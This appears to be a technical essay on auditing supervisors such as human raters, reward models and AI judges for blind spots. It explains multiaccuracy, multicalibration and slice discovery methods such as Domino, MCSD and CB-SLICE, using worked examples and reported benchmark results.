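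Wrong grades in the validation set cause a more basic problem. Suppose one candidate model copies the supervisor's 120 wrong grades on answers with invented sources, while another grades all 200 such answers correctly, and the two agree on everything else. Measured against the supervisor's grades, the first model's average accuracy is 1.2 points higher. Group labels would make the comparison even more misleading, because the first model would score 100% on answers with invented sources and the second 40%. Measured against trusted labels, the second model scores higher. A random sample of 1,000 answers with trusted labels would contain about 12 on which the models differ, and the second would be right on all of them, even if nobody had labelled which answers have invented sources.

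## Training a second model to predict the errors

Researchers can use a sample of trusted labels to help choose between finished models, and also to train an *auditor*, a second model that predicts where the first one errs. The auditor needs the cases, the first model's judgements and the trusted labels, but not the first model's inner workings, so the judgements could also come from a human rater.

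*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) develops this idea for classifiers. Its auditor learns to predict the *residual*, f(x) − y(x), where f(x) is the probability the classifier gives to "yes" for case x, and y(x) is the correct label, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A residual of 0.9 means the classifier gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the correct answer was "no".

### What multiaccuracy requires

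The definition starts from a class of test functions, each of which gives every case a number c(x) between −1 and 1. A model is *multiaccurate* if, for every function c in the class,

average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The simplest test function is 1 inside some region and 0 outside it. The average is then the region's share of all cases multiplied by the mean residual inside it. A second function, −1 inside the region and 0 outside, catches residuals of the opposite sign.

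In the running example, count an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, and suppose that every answer with an invented source is incorrect. The supervisor approves 120 of these 200 answers, so the mean residual in the region is 0.6. The region contains 2% of the answers, which gives

0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012

An audit with a tolerance of α = 0.02 would pass this supervisor, even though the supervisor misgrades most answers with invented sources. The audit would detect the problem only if α were below 0.012.

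Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose the supervisor often misreads tables, and among 200 answers that contain one, it approves 60 incorrect answers and rejects 60 correct ones. Its error rate is again 60%, but the mean residual is zero. Auditing the approved and rejected answers separately solves this, because every error has a residual of +1 among the approved answers and −1 among the rejected ones. Each half then gives an average of 0.006 in one direction, so α has to be even smaller.

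### Multiaccuracy Boost

Nobody can list every region worth testing, so the auditor has to learn which ones matter. Kim and colleagues used simple auditors, such as a shallow decision tree or ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights). Their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, uses the auditor to correct the classifier as well:

1. Divide the cases into those that the original classifier labels "yes" and those that it labels "no".
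2. Compute the residuals on a sample of cases with trusted labels. Fit the auditor to them three times: on all the cases, on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases.
3. Keep the fitted function h with the largest average of h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)). If this average is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply the classifier's odds of "yes" for each case in that part of the data by e^(−ηh(x)), where η sets the size of the correction.
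5. Return to step 2 with the corrected classifier, ideally with a fresh sample.

For example, suppose the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of "yes", or odds of 4 to 1, and the auditor predicts a residual of 0.6. With η = 1, the odds fall to about 2.2 to 1 and the probability to 69%. If η is small enough, each correction lowers the classifier's average loss by at least α²/16, so the process must end.

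Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the error rate in a region once the classifier has passed the audit:

error rate in the region ≤ 2(α + τ) / γ

The region must contain at least a fraction γ of all cases. The ideal test function for it is 0 outside the region. Inside, it is 1 where the correct label is "no" and −1 where the correct label is "yes". The number τ is the average distance between this ideal function and the closest function in the class. If the region consists of answers with an invented source, the correct label is always "no", so the ideal function is 1 everywhere inside the region and 0 outside.

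With γ = 0.02 and α = 0.001, the limit is 10% if some test function marks the region perfectly. If the closest function misses 20 of the region's 200 answers and wrongly includes 20 others, τ is 40/10,000 = 0.004 and the limit rises to 50%. Once α + τ reaches 0.01, half the region's share of the cases, the limit is 100% and the guarantee rules nothing out. A smaller α also requires more trusted labels. The paper's general estimate of how many grows with 1/α², which is a million when α is 0.001, before further factors for the complexity of the test functions and the number of rounds. Kim and colleagues did not try to tighten this estimate, and their experiments used far fewer labels.

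A "do no harm" guarantee limits how much the correction can raise the error rate in groups that the classifier already serves well. If the auditor tests a region containing a fraction γ of the cases, the corrected classifier's error rate there is at most 4α/γ plus three times the original rate. With α = 0.001, an error rate of 1% could rise to about 4% in a region with half the cases and to 23% in a region with 2% of them. Kim and colleagues call the guarantee very pessimistic and expect no increase in practice.

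### Faces, incomes and an artificial disease

The researchers tested the method on three tasks without giving the auditor anyone's race or gender. In the first, a network was trained on more than 200,000 CelebA portraits to tell men from women. It was 98.4% accurate on other CelebA portraits but did much worse on PPB, a small collection of faces balanced by gender and skin colour. In the second, the researchers added an invented disease to real health records. The disease followed a different rule in each of four groups defined by age and sex, and neither the classifier nor the auditor received age or sex. The third task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

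| Task | Cases used for auditing | Group | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces (PPB) | 855 | Dark-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Gender from faces (PPB) | 855 | Light-skinned women | 23.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Gender from faces (PPB) | 855 | Men | 55.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Artificial disease | 4,000 | Older women | 15.0% | 36.8% | 26.5% |
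| Artificial disease | 4,000 | Younger women | 24.6% | 24.9% | 22.7% |
| Artificial disease | 4,000 | Men | 60.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Income | 3,017 | White men | 62.9% | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| Income | 3,017 | Black women | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Overall error fell from 9.9% to 3.9% on PPB, from 18.9% to 16.0% for the disease and from 19.3% to 14.7% for income. The PPB test set had only 415 portraits, so the fall for dark-skinned women amounts to about 24 fewer mistakes among 88 people, and the rise for men amounts to about three more among 230.

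The face and disease results are good evidence that an auditor can repair errors in a group that nobody has labelled. The income result is weaker evidence, because the error fell most for white men, the largest group. The original classifier may simply have had room to improve, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poor initial training may explain some of their gains.

In a second test on faces, the method reduced error from 23.1% to 11.3% for women but raised it from 0.7% to 3.2% for men. The photographs came from a collection called LFW+a, and 79% of them showed men, a share much like that in the training data. The paper reports that overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but the separate rates for women and men imply that it fell only to about 4.9%.

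For comparison, the researchers retrained the last two layers of the gender network on the same audit data. Retraining did better than Multiaccuracy Boost on PPB, with an error rate of 6.8% for dark-skinned women, but worse when the audit set was much smaller. It also requires access to the network's inner workings, which a customer of a commercial model doesn't have and a human rater can't provide.

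### Which embedding the auditor uses

For the face tests, the auditor used an embedding from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. Such a network has to keep details like skin colour, which a network trained only to recognise gender can discard. On PPB, the error rate for dark-skinned women was 12.5% with the autoencoder's embedding, 13.6% with the gender network's last layer and 17.0% with its second-to-last layer.

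The advantage is modest, at 11 mistakes against 12 or 15, and results for men were slightly better with the gender network's own layers. But it is consistent with GEORGE, which got better results on CelebA with an outside network's embedding. An auditor that works from a reward model's embedding could similarly miss whatever the reward model has learned to ignore.

People can also inspect the auditor's predictions to see what the likely errors have in common. In the first round on PPB, the three portraits with the largest predicted residuals all showed women, and those with the smallest showed men in suits. After one correction, the largest predicted residuals were all for dark-skinned women. The auditor gave a rule for locating the errors, and a person could describe that rule by looking at the portraits. Researchers have since used this kind of auditor as a baseline for slice discovery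 methods, which search directly for describable groups of errors.

### Multicalibration

A multiaccurate model can still be overconfident. Suppose a model gives half the cases in some region a 90% chance of "yes" and the other half a 10% chance, when the true shares are 70% and 30%. The mean residuals for the two halves are 0.2 and −0.2, so they average to zero over the region.

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that "yes" is correct for 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes". *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every region of a chosen class, including overlapping regions. Multiaccuracy Boost applies a coarse version of this requirement by auditing "yes" and "no" cases separately.

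Their algorithm looks for a region and a band of predictions in which the average residual is too large, shifts those predictions, and repeats. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), these corrections only reduce the model's squared error, but they make the model more complex. In theory, then, fairness to many groups need not reduce overall accuracy.

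### Why a clean audit proves little

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race. A check on race or gender alone therefore shows no disparity, although the classifier rejects every black woman.

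Checking combinations solves this when there are few attributes. But with 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than a million ways to choose which ones a person must have, and each further attribute doubles the number. The main obstacle is the computing time needed to search these combinations rather than the amount of data, because the number of cases needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

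Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, a known problem in learning theory. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) defines the problem in terms of a learner that receives examples with numerical targets. If some function in a given class correlates with the targets by at least α, the learner must find a function that correlates with them by at least β, which may be smaller than α. "Agnostic" means that no function in the class has to fit the targets well, and "weak" means that a slight correlation is enough.

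An auditor faces exactly this task when the targets are residuals. Kearns and colleagues measured unfairness differently, for example by unequal rates of wrongly accepted cases, but found a similar connection. A fast auditor that always succeeded would also solve learning problems that researchers have good reason to think no fast method can solve. This is true even for regions defined by simple combinations of attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) adds that it is hard even to tell whether some group is harmed, without identifying it.

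These results concern the worst case. An ordinary learning algorithm can still audit a particular dataset if it can predict the residuals there. Kearns and colleagues successfully used simple regression to search for unfairness in crime data with 18 protected attributes. But when an auditor finds nothing, either no region is bad or the search failed. *Distribution-Specific Auditing* describes a way to rule out a failed search for some well-behaved kinds of data. A researcher first tests that the data are of that kind, and if they pass, an audit that finds nothing guarantees that no region is bad.

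The class of regions the auditor can search must also be limited. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, but that set, like the list of the supervisor's 500 errors, doesn't help predict errors on new cases. A very flexible auditor will find many regions that look bad only by chance.

### Large tests on real data

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. They listed 10 to 20 groups for each dataset and measured the worst group's calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

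On tables of personal records, such as incomes and credit defaults, the algorithms rarely helped neural networks trained in the standard way. These networks were already nearly as well calibrated on their worst group as the best settings could make them. Mortgage data were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07. The algorithms did help models that started out badly calibrated.

They were more useful for text and images, where one of them reduced the worst group's error in five of six comparisons. The largest reduction was from 0.07 to 0.02, on images of tissue. For a language model on CivilComments, the error fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. Isotonic regression is an old method that ignores groups and applies one rising curve to all of a model's predictions. This result suggests that much of the worst group's error came from a general fault in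 the model's confidence and little was specific to the group.

Good results also required labels that the model had not trained on. A neural network fits its training labels so closely that few residuals remain for an auditor to learn from. Reusing the training data usually did not help or made the worst group's calibration worse. On the mortgage data, reserving 40% of the training data for the correction gave the best calibration for the worst group but lowered accuracy by about two points.

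Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report better results from a method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. They found that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection. MCGrad therefore asks only for a list of features, such as age and country, and looks for the regions itself:

1. Give a learning algorithm each case's features together with the model's current prediction.
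2. Train a series of small decision trees to correct the model, with each tree addressing errors that the earlier ones left.
3. Repeat with the corrected predictions, because a correction in one region can create an error in another.
4. Stop when the loss on separate validation data no longer falls. If the first round makes it worse, keep the original model.

A tree takes the current prediction as one of its inputs, so it can pick out a region like "people under 30 whose predictions are between 0.6 and 0.7". Earlier algorithms have to round predictions to a fixed set of values at every step, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies this as one reason they are awkward to use.

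Tax and colleagues corrected a simple linear classifier on 11 public datasets. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, and the table shows the average reduction:

| Method | Many groups generated from the features | Short list of chosen groups | Told the chosen groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% | No |
| DFMC, another tree-based method | 11.9% | 51% | Yes |
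| The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1.4% | 36% | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% | No |

The methods that received the chosen groups did much better on those groups than on others. MCGrad did about equally well on both, which is what a search for unknown regions needs. In live tests at Meta, it significantly outperformed a standard calibration method on 24 of 27 models. In offline tests on 120 other models, it reduced the loss for 88.7%. When results got noticeably worse, the usual cause was an engineer's mistake, such as drawing the training and test data from different populations.

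Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. MCGrad's improvement was 93% on a dataset with 3.2 million people, but only 4% on one with 30,000 and 2.8% on one with 11,000. The datasets of personal records that Hansen and colleagues used had at most about 200,000 people. The measures also differ, and statistical evidence of a small error grows with the size of the dataset even if the error stays the same size.

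### Auditing a supervisor

To audit a supervisor, a researcher replaces the classifier's predictions with the supervisor's judgements and computes the residuals against trusted labels. The rest of the method stays the same, whether the supervisor is a human rater, a reward model or an AI judge. The trusted labels must be new, because a reward model may make few errors on the comparisons it trained on, just as the neural networks above left few residuals on their training data.

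The number of trusted labels may be a serious limit. MCGrad's default settings require at least 160 cases in each final branch of a tree. To isolate the answers with invented sources, which make up 2% of the total, it would need about 8,000 trusted labels. An engineer could lower this minimum, but that would raise the risk of finding patterns that are due only to chance. The 855 portraits were enough on PPB partly because dark-skinned women made up about a fifth of the cases and the classifier misclassified about 40% of them.

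The auditor also needs inputs that distinguish the region. Suppose it can tell that an answer cites a source but not whether the source exists. Leaving aside the supervisor's other errors, the 2,000 answers with citations have a mean residual of 120/2,000 = 0.06, so a test function that marks all of them has the same average as one that marks only the invented sources:

0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012

The audit therefore detects a problem but corrects it poorly. Lowering the score of every answer with a citation by 0.06 brings the group's mean residual to zero. But the mean residual is still 0.54 for the 200 answers with invented sources, and it is now −0.06 for the other 1,800. The corrected supervisor passes every test available to this auditor, yet still approves most of the answers it wrongly approved before. The auditor could separate the two kinds of answer with a feature that records whether each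 source appears in a library catalogue.

Without trusted labels, multiaccuracy has a more limited use. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, study training data with wrong labels concentrated in some groups. Under standard training, those labels can also affect predictions for other groups. For instance, if half the correct labels are "yes" and a model must give every case the same answer, a few wrong labels can change the majority and therefore the answer for every case. Hu and colleagues adapt multiaccuracy so that wrong labels in one group can change the average prediction in another by only a small amount, provided the groups don't overlap. This could limit how much a supervisor's blind spot affects other kinds of case, but it wouldn't correct the errors inside the blind spot.

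### Finding where a person adds information

The same calculation can show where a human supervisor knows something that an algorithm doesn't. Suppose an algorithm gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 300 of them do have it. A doctor then flags 200 of the patients as ill. The doctor's flag can serve as a test function for the algorithm's residuals:

| Flagged patients who are ill | Unflagged patients who are ill | What the flag adds |
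|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 800 (22.5%) | Information that the algorithm lacks |
| 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | Nothing |
| 20 of 200 (10%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | Information, but the doctor reads it the wrong way round |

A hospital that repeated this for different kinds of patient could learn when to rely on the doctor and when to rely on the algorithm. The last row would indicate a blind spot in the doctor's judgement, even if the doctor was accurate overall.

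The algorithm should be multicalibrated first. Otherwise it might underestimate the risk for older patients, and a doctor who flagged everyone over 70 would appear to have information the algorithm lacked, even though it already had each patient's age. The hospital must also learn whether the unflagged patients were ill, to avoid the selective labels problem.

The comparison could also help distinguish judges' use of private information from their errors in cases like the puzzling bail decisions in Harris County. If judges' decisions still predicted outcomes among defendants with the same calculated risk, this would be evidence that the judges were making good use of facts missing from the database.

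## Slice discovery and how often its findings are right

An auditor predicts where errors are likely, but someone still has to work out what the predicted errors have in common. *Slice discovery* methods help with this by looking for *slices*, groups of cases that a model handles badly and that share a feature people could describe. Most of these methods output sets of cases for people to inspect, and some add a phrase describing each set. Researchers designed nearly all of them for image classifiers.

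### Domino

Eyuboglu and colleagues developed Domino, which later papers usually take as their standard of comparison. It needs a set of labelled images and a classifier's predictions for them:

1. *Embed.* Turn each image into an embedding with a network such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions. CLIP gives text embeddings of the same kind, so a picture of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog".
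2. *Slice.* Sort the images into 25 groups and keep those in which the predictions differ most from the labels.
3. *Describe.* Find the phrase that lies closest to each remaining group.

In the second step, Domino fits a Gaussian mixture, as GEORGE does, but not only to the embeddings. It assumes that each group j has its own cloud of embeddings z, its own mix of labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. It then looks for the groups that maximise

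Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ ]

where i runs over the images and P(j) is the share of images in group j.

Domino would group images by appearance alone if the weight γ were 0, whereas a large γ makes it group them mainly by the kind of mistake the classifier made. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. If 90% of the predictions in one group are "no", but only 10% in another, a prediction of "no" favours the first group by 9 to 1 when γ is 1 and by about 3.5 billion to 1 when γ is 10. The weight has to be large because an embedding contains more than a hundred numbers, each of which also affects the image's grouping. Adding each image's loss to its embedding and then clustering in the ordinary way often failed, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss.

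Spotlight, an earlier method by d'Eon and colleagues, searches the embeddings for a region where the average loss is high. It doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed cases, since both have a high loss. Domino uses the label and the prediction separately, so its slices tend to contain a single kind of error.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. If that class is birds, the subtraction removes what all birds have in common and leaves what is unusual about the birds in the slice. Domino then outputs the candidate phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For one large photograph collection, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. Domino can only output phrases from its list, but this list was broad enough that nobody had to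 suspect a particular weakness in advance.

### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings to measure how often slice discovery works. Each setting has a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one planted slice on which the classifier's accuracy is more than ten points lower than elsewhere. Of these settings, 984 use photographs, 221 use chest X-rays and 30 use recordings of brain activity. The last two columns of the table cover only photographs.

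| Kind of slice | How the researchers planted it | Settings | Domino's first phrase was right | One of its first ten was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | One subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlated | The label is linked to another attribute, and the slice breaks the link | 706 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrongly labelled | One subclass has 1% to 30% wrong labels | 327 | 39.0% | 48.7% |

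Each discovered slice was scored by the share of its ten highest-ranked cases that came from the planted slice. By this standard, Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A trained classifier may also have weak spots that nobody planted, but finding those did not count toward the score.

Much of Domino's advantage came from an outside network's embedding. On photographs, embeddings from CLIP and BiT (the general image network that had helped GEORGE on CelebA) both scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller for correlated slices. For example, a classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its own embedding separates X-rays with and without drains.

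On correlated slices, a very simple baseline beat Domino's mixture model. It sorts cases into the cells of the *confusion matrix*, the table that counts cases by correct label and prediction. If a classifier relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so the cell for missed collapsed lungs is already close to the planted slice. Anyone auditing a supervisor could start the same way, by reading wrongly approved and wrongly rejected answers separately. In the running example, if half of the 380 errors on other answers are wrong approvals, then 120 of the 310 wrongly approved answers (39%) cite invented sources. A random ten of the wrongly approved answers would include about four of these, enough for a reader who looks up the sources to see a pattern.

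### Slices with wrong labels

The wrongly labelled settings test something easier than finding a supervisor's blind spot, although they seem the closest match to it. At most 30% of the labels in the chosen subclass were wrong, with no pattern to which ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues also assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, so the labels Domino uses to decide what counts as an error would contain the same mistakes.

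A classifier can learn the right answers for such a subclass, because random mistakes in the labels cancel out. It then disagrees with up to 30% of the labels there, and Domino can use those disagreements to locate the subclass.

A real blind spot can reverse this, as it can for JTT. If a classifier learns to approve every answer with an invented source, it disagrees with the supervisor only on the 80 such answers that the supervisor rightly rejected. Domino might find those 80 and even correctly describe what they have in common, but a reader would blame only the classifier.

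Like an auditor, Domino would work better if we replaced the predictions with the supervisor's judgements and the class labels with trusted labels.

### What makes a blind spot hard to find

Plumb and colleagues' experiments come closer to this arrangement. Their test, SpotCheck, uses the classifiers described earlier, which learned to detect squares from partly mislabelled pictures of shapes. The labels on the test pictures are all correct, so they resemble trusted labels, and each classifier resembles a supervisor with known blind spots.

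They trained 100 classifiers, each with one to three blind spots. Every blind spot was a combination of five to seven features, such as the colour, texture and position of the shapes. Each slice discovery method could return up to ten sets of pictures. A set counted as correct if at least 80% of it came from a single blind spot. A blind spot counted as found if the correct sets together contained at least 80% of it.

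The researchers also tested a method of their own, PlaneSpot:

1. Compress the classifier's embedding of each picture to two numbers.
2. Add the classifier's confidence as a third number.
3. Cluster the pictures with a Gaussian mixture.
4. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

In the running example, a cluster of the 200 answers with invented sources would score 0.6 × 120 = 72. A cluster of all 2,000 answers with citations would contain about 190 errors and score about 18, so the narrower, more useful group ranks higher.

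The researchers repeated the test on photographs, lowering the threshold to 50%. The classifiers learned to detect animals and had blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Barlow, another earlier method in the comparison, uses a decision tree to divide the images.

| Method | Shapes: blind spots found | Shapes: returned sets that were wrong | Photographs: blind spots found |
|---|---|---|---|
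| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even with the easier threshold, the best method found fewer than half of the blind spots in photographs. Blind spots in real supervisors would probably be harder to find, because the classifiers in the shape experiments were wrong about almost every picture in a blind spot, while the supervisor in the running example judges 40% of the answers with invented sources correctly.

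Every method found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them, often because it merged several into one set. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a supervisor to have many faults. Plumb and colleagues also cite work showing that fixing one blind spot often makes others worse. On the pictures of shapes, most methods did worse on blind spots defined by more features, which are rarer than those defined by fewer. All the methods had trouble with blind spots defined partly by the square's position in the picture.

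Two versions of Spotlight with different settings found almost the same share of blind spots on average, but differed in how well they found simple and complex ones. A single setting may therefore never find all of a model's blind spots, and it is hard to tell which settings to try without already knowing some of the blind spots.

### Looking for compact groups

A slice is easier to describe if its members resemble one another. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of this resemblance, *manifold compactness*, that needs no group labels. They link each case to the ten cases with the most similar embeddings. A slice's compactness is the number of links between its members, divided by the number of members.

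Their method, MCSD, gives each case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on case i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is among the ten nearest neighbours of case i and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards errors, and the second rewards links inside the slice. The weights can add up to at most a chosen share of the data, 1% or 5% in the experiments, and the cases with the largest weights form the slice. Outside the benchmark, Yu and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most compact slice with accuracy at least 15 points below average. Choosing λ this way needs correct labels but no group labels.

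They compared methods on 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark. The figures show the average share of a slice's ten highest-ranked cases that came from the planted slice:

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

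MCSD did best on all three kinds of slice, by about nine to eleven points. PlaneSpot, which won in its developers' tests, came last here, so rankings depend heavily on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues also found that the classifiers did better than average on some of the benchmark's planted slices, so a method could lose credit for missing a weak spot that didn't exist. They avoided this by using only the worst slice in each setting.

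A good description of a slice can help fix the model. On CelebA, the people in the blond slice that MCSD found were mostly men. Adding more pictures of blond men to the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random pictures raised it to 42.4%.

The most interesting slice for studying supervisors came from CivilComments. A classifier recognised only 25.2% of the toxic comments in this slice, compared with 61.2% of all toxic comments. Yu and colleagues asked ChatGPT how ten comments from the slice differed from ten other toxic comments. ChatGPT described the slice as detailed discussions that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments, agreed that most were positive about minorities, and concluded that the classifier was too lenient towards such comments. But crowdworkers supplied the toxicity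 labels, and the same slice would have appeared if they had wrongly marked these comments as toxic. In that case, the blind spot would have been the crowdworkers' rather than the classifier's. Yu and colleagues say only that some of the comments are actually toxic.

### Naming the attributes first

Domino finds a slice and then looks for words to describe it, and the words can be nonsense. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, cite "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example from earlier work. Their method reverses the order:

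1. A GPT model proposes attributes that might cause errors, such as an object's pose, the background or the lighting. To find some of them, it compares pairs of images from the dataset.
2. The model lists the possible values of each attribute and assigns one to every image.
3. A search algorithm measures the classifier's accuracy for each value and combination of values.

As in audits for unfairness, there can be far too many combinations of conditions to check one by one. HiBug2 drops any combination with fewer than ten images, since adding another condition can't make the group larger. It can't prune by accuracy this way, because a group with high accuracy may contain a small subgroup with low accuracy. The search ran 510 times faster than a naive one and found about 500 slices on which CLIP did badly.

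As with small clusters, some of these groups will look bad by chance. If a model errs at random on 5% of cases, a group of ten has about a 1.2% chance of containing three or more errors, so about 115 of 10,000 such groups would have a measured accuracy of 70% or less. HiBug2 removes groups that do better than the larger groups they belong to, but this doesn't remove those that look bad by chance, so the remaining groups still need a statistical test on new cases.

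### Tracing errors to concepts

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, looks for the cause of an error inside the model. It requires a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts a list of concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. It has three steps:

1. Take the cases that the model misclassified, and find the concepts that would change its output most if someone set them to "present" or "absent".
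2. Cluster the misclassified cases by the model's scores for these concepts, so that members of a slice tend to share both the same true concepts and the same mistakes about them.
3. Name each slice after the concepts that most affect which cases belong to it.

This can reveal more than a label such as "landbirds on water" does. In one slice from Waterbirds, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The water background could not fully explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In another dataset, where the task was to add two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE found that the model often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, a fault that nobody had planted.

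Konforti and colleagues compared five methods on concept bottleneck models for four datasets. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, and MNIST-Sum is the digit-adding task. The first figure in each cell is the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked cases that belong to the matching hidden group. The second is the same share for the whole slice.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
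|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 5% / 4% | 0% / 9% | 20% / 10% | 5% / 1% |
| GEORGE | 22% / 13% | 49% / 17% | 83% / 69% | 17% / 9% |
| HiBug2 | 20% / 25% | 55% / 51% | 60% / 49% | 50% / 56% |
| Domino | 72% / 17% | 63% / 45% | 70% / 51% | 44% / 20% |
| CB-SLICE | 78% / 70% | 92% / 66% | 82% / 76% | 95% / 90% |

Scores based on only the ten highest-ranked cases can overstate how much of a slice comes from the right group. On Waterbirds, 72% of Domino's highest-ranked images came from the right group, but only 17% of its whole slice did. Someone might describe the group correctly after looking at ten images, but retraining a model on the whole slice would mostly use images from other groups.

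CB-SLICE's lead is impressive, but on all four datasets its list of concepts already included the attributes that define the hidden groups, such as the background in Waterbirds and blond hair in CelebA. The results therefore show that it can pick the right attributes from a list, but not that it can find one missing from the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse when the list is incomplete.

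Most supervisors don't have a concept layer, but an AI judge that scores an answer on fixed criteria before grading it has a similar structure. If none of the criteria covers whether the answer's sources exist, CB-SLICE couldn't accurately name the judge's failure to catch made-up sources.

### What people conclude from slices

The tests so far compare slices with groups that researchers already knew. In the study mentioned earlier, Johnson and colleagues instead tested whether slices help people reach true conclusions about a model's natural errors. They used photographs of everyday scenes and a network that detects objects in them. For five kinds of object, including giraffes, trains and broccoli, they produced slices with Domino and PlaneSpot, and drew random samples of the network's mistakes for comparison.

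Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of up to 20 images, without being told which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they described the kind of picture they thought the network did badly on, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers found at least 15 new matching images for 136 of them, and counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

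| What the participants saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Slices from Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Domino's result is good evidence that slice discovery can help people, but about a quarter of the conclusions were still wrong. PlaneSpot did worse than Domino, even though some of the researchers who ran the study had developed it. The study left out the 44 descriptions with too few matching images, so it provides little evidence about rare kinds of case, where a search would be most useful.

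How well a description fitted its slice did not predict whether it was correct. On average, participants' descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 images in slices from the two methods, compared with 9 of 20 random mistakes, and participants found the slices easier to describe than the random mistakes. But descriptions that matched at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. This weakens the case for judging methods by how coherent their slices are. Yu and colleagues give compactness more weight than low accuracy when they compare methods, because they consider compact slices easier to interpret.

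Three participants described each slice. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest using this disagreement, since several people can propose more explanations to test than one person can. People would probably disagree more about a supervisor's errors on long written answers than about photographs, because a text has many more features that someone might notice.

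### Why a harmless group can look bad

A slice made up of errors can leave out similar cases that the model got right, as in the example of zebras with people. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 answers in the running example contain a numbered list, and that the supervisor misgrades 150 of them. Its error rate on these answers is 5%, the same as its overall rate, so it is no more likely to misgrade an answer with a list. But a search could easily return a slice of 20 misgraded answers that all contain lists. The description "contains a numbered list" would fit every answer in the slice, and the error rate in the slice would be 100%.

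The slice shows how common a feature is among the errors, while a blind spot depends on how common errors are among the cases with that feature. The two are related as follows:

error rate in the group = share of all errors that fall in the group × overall error rate / share of all cases that belong to the group

For the two groups in the example, this gives:

- numbered lists: 30% × 5% / 30% = 5%
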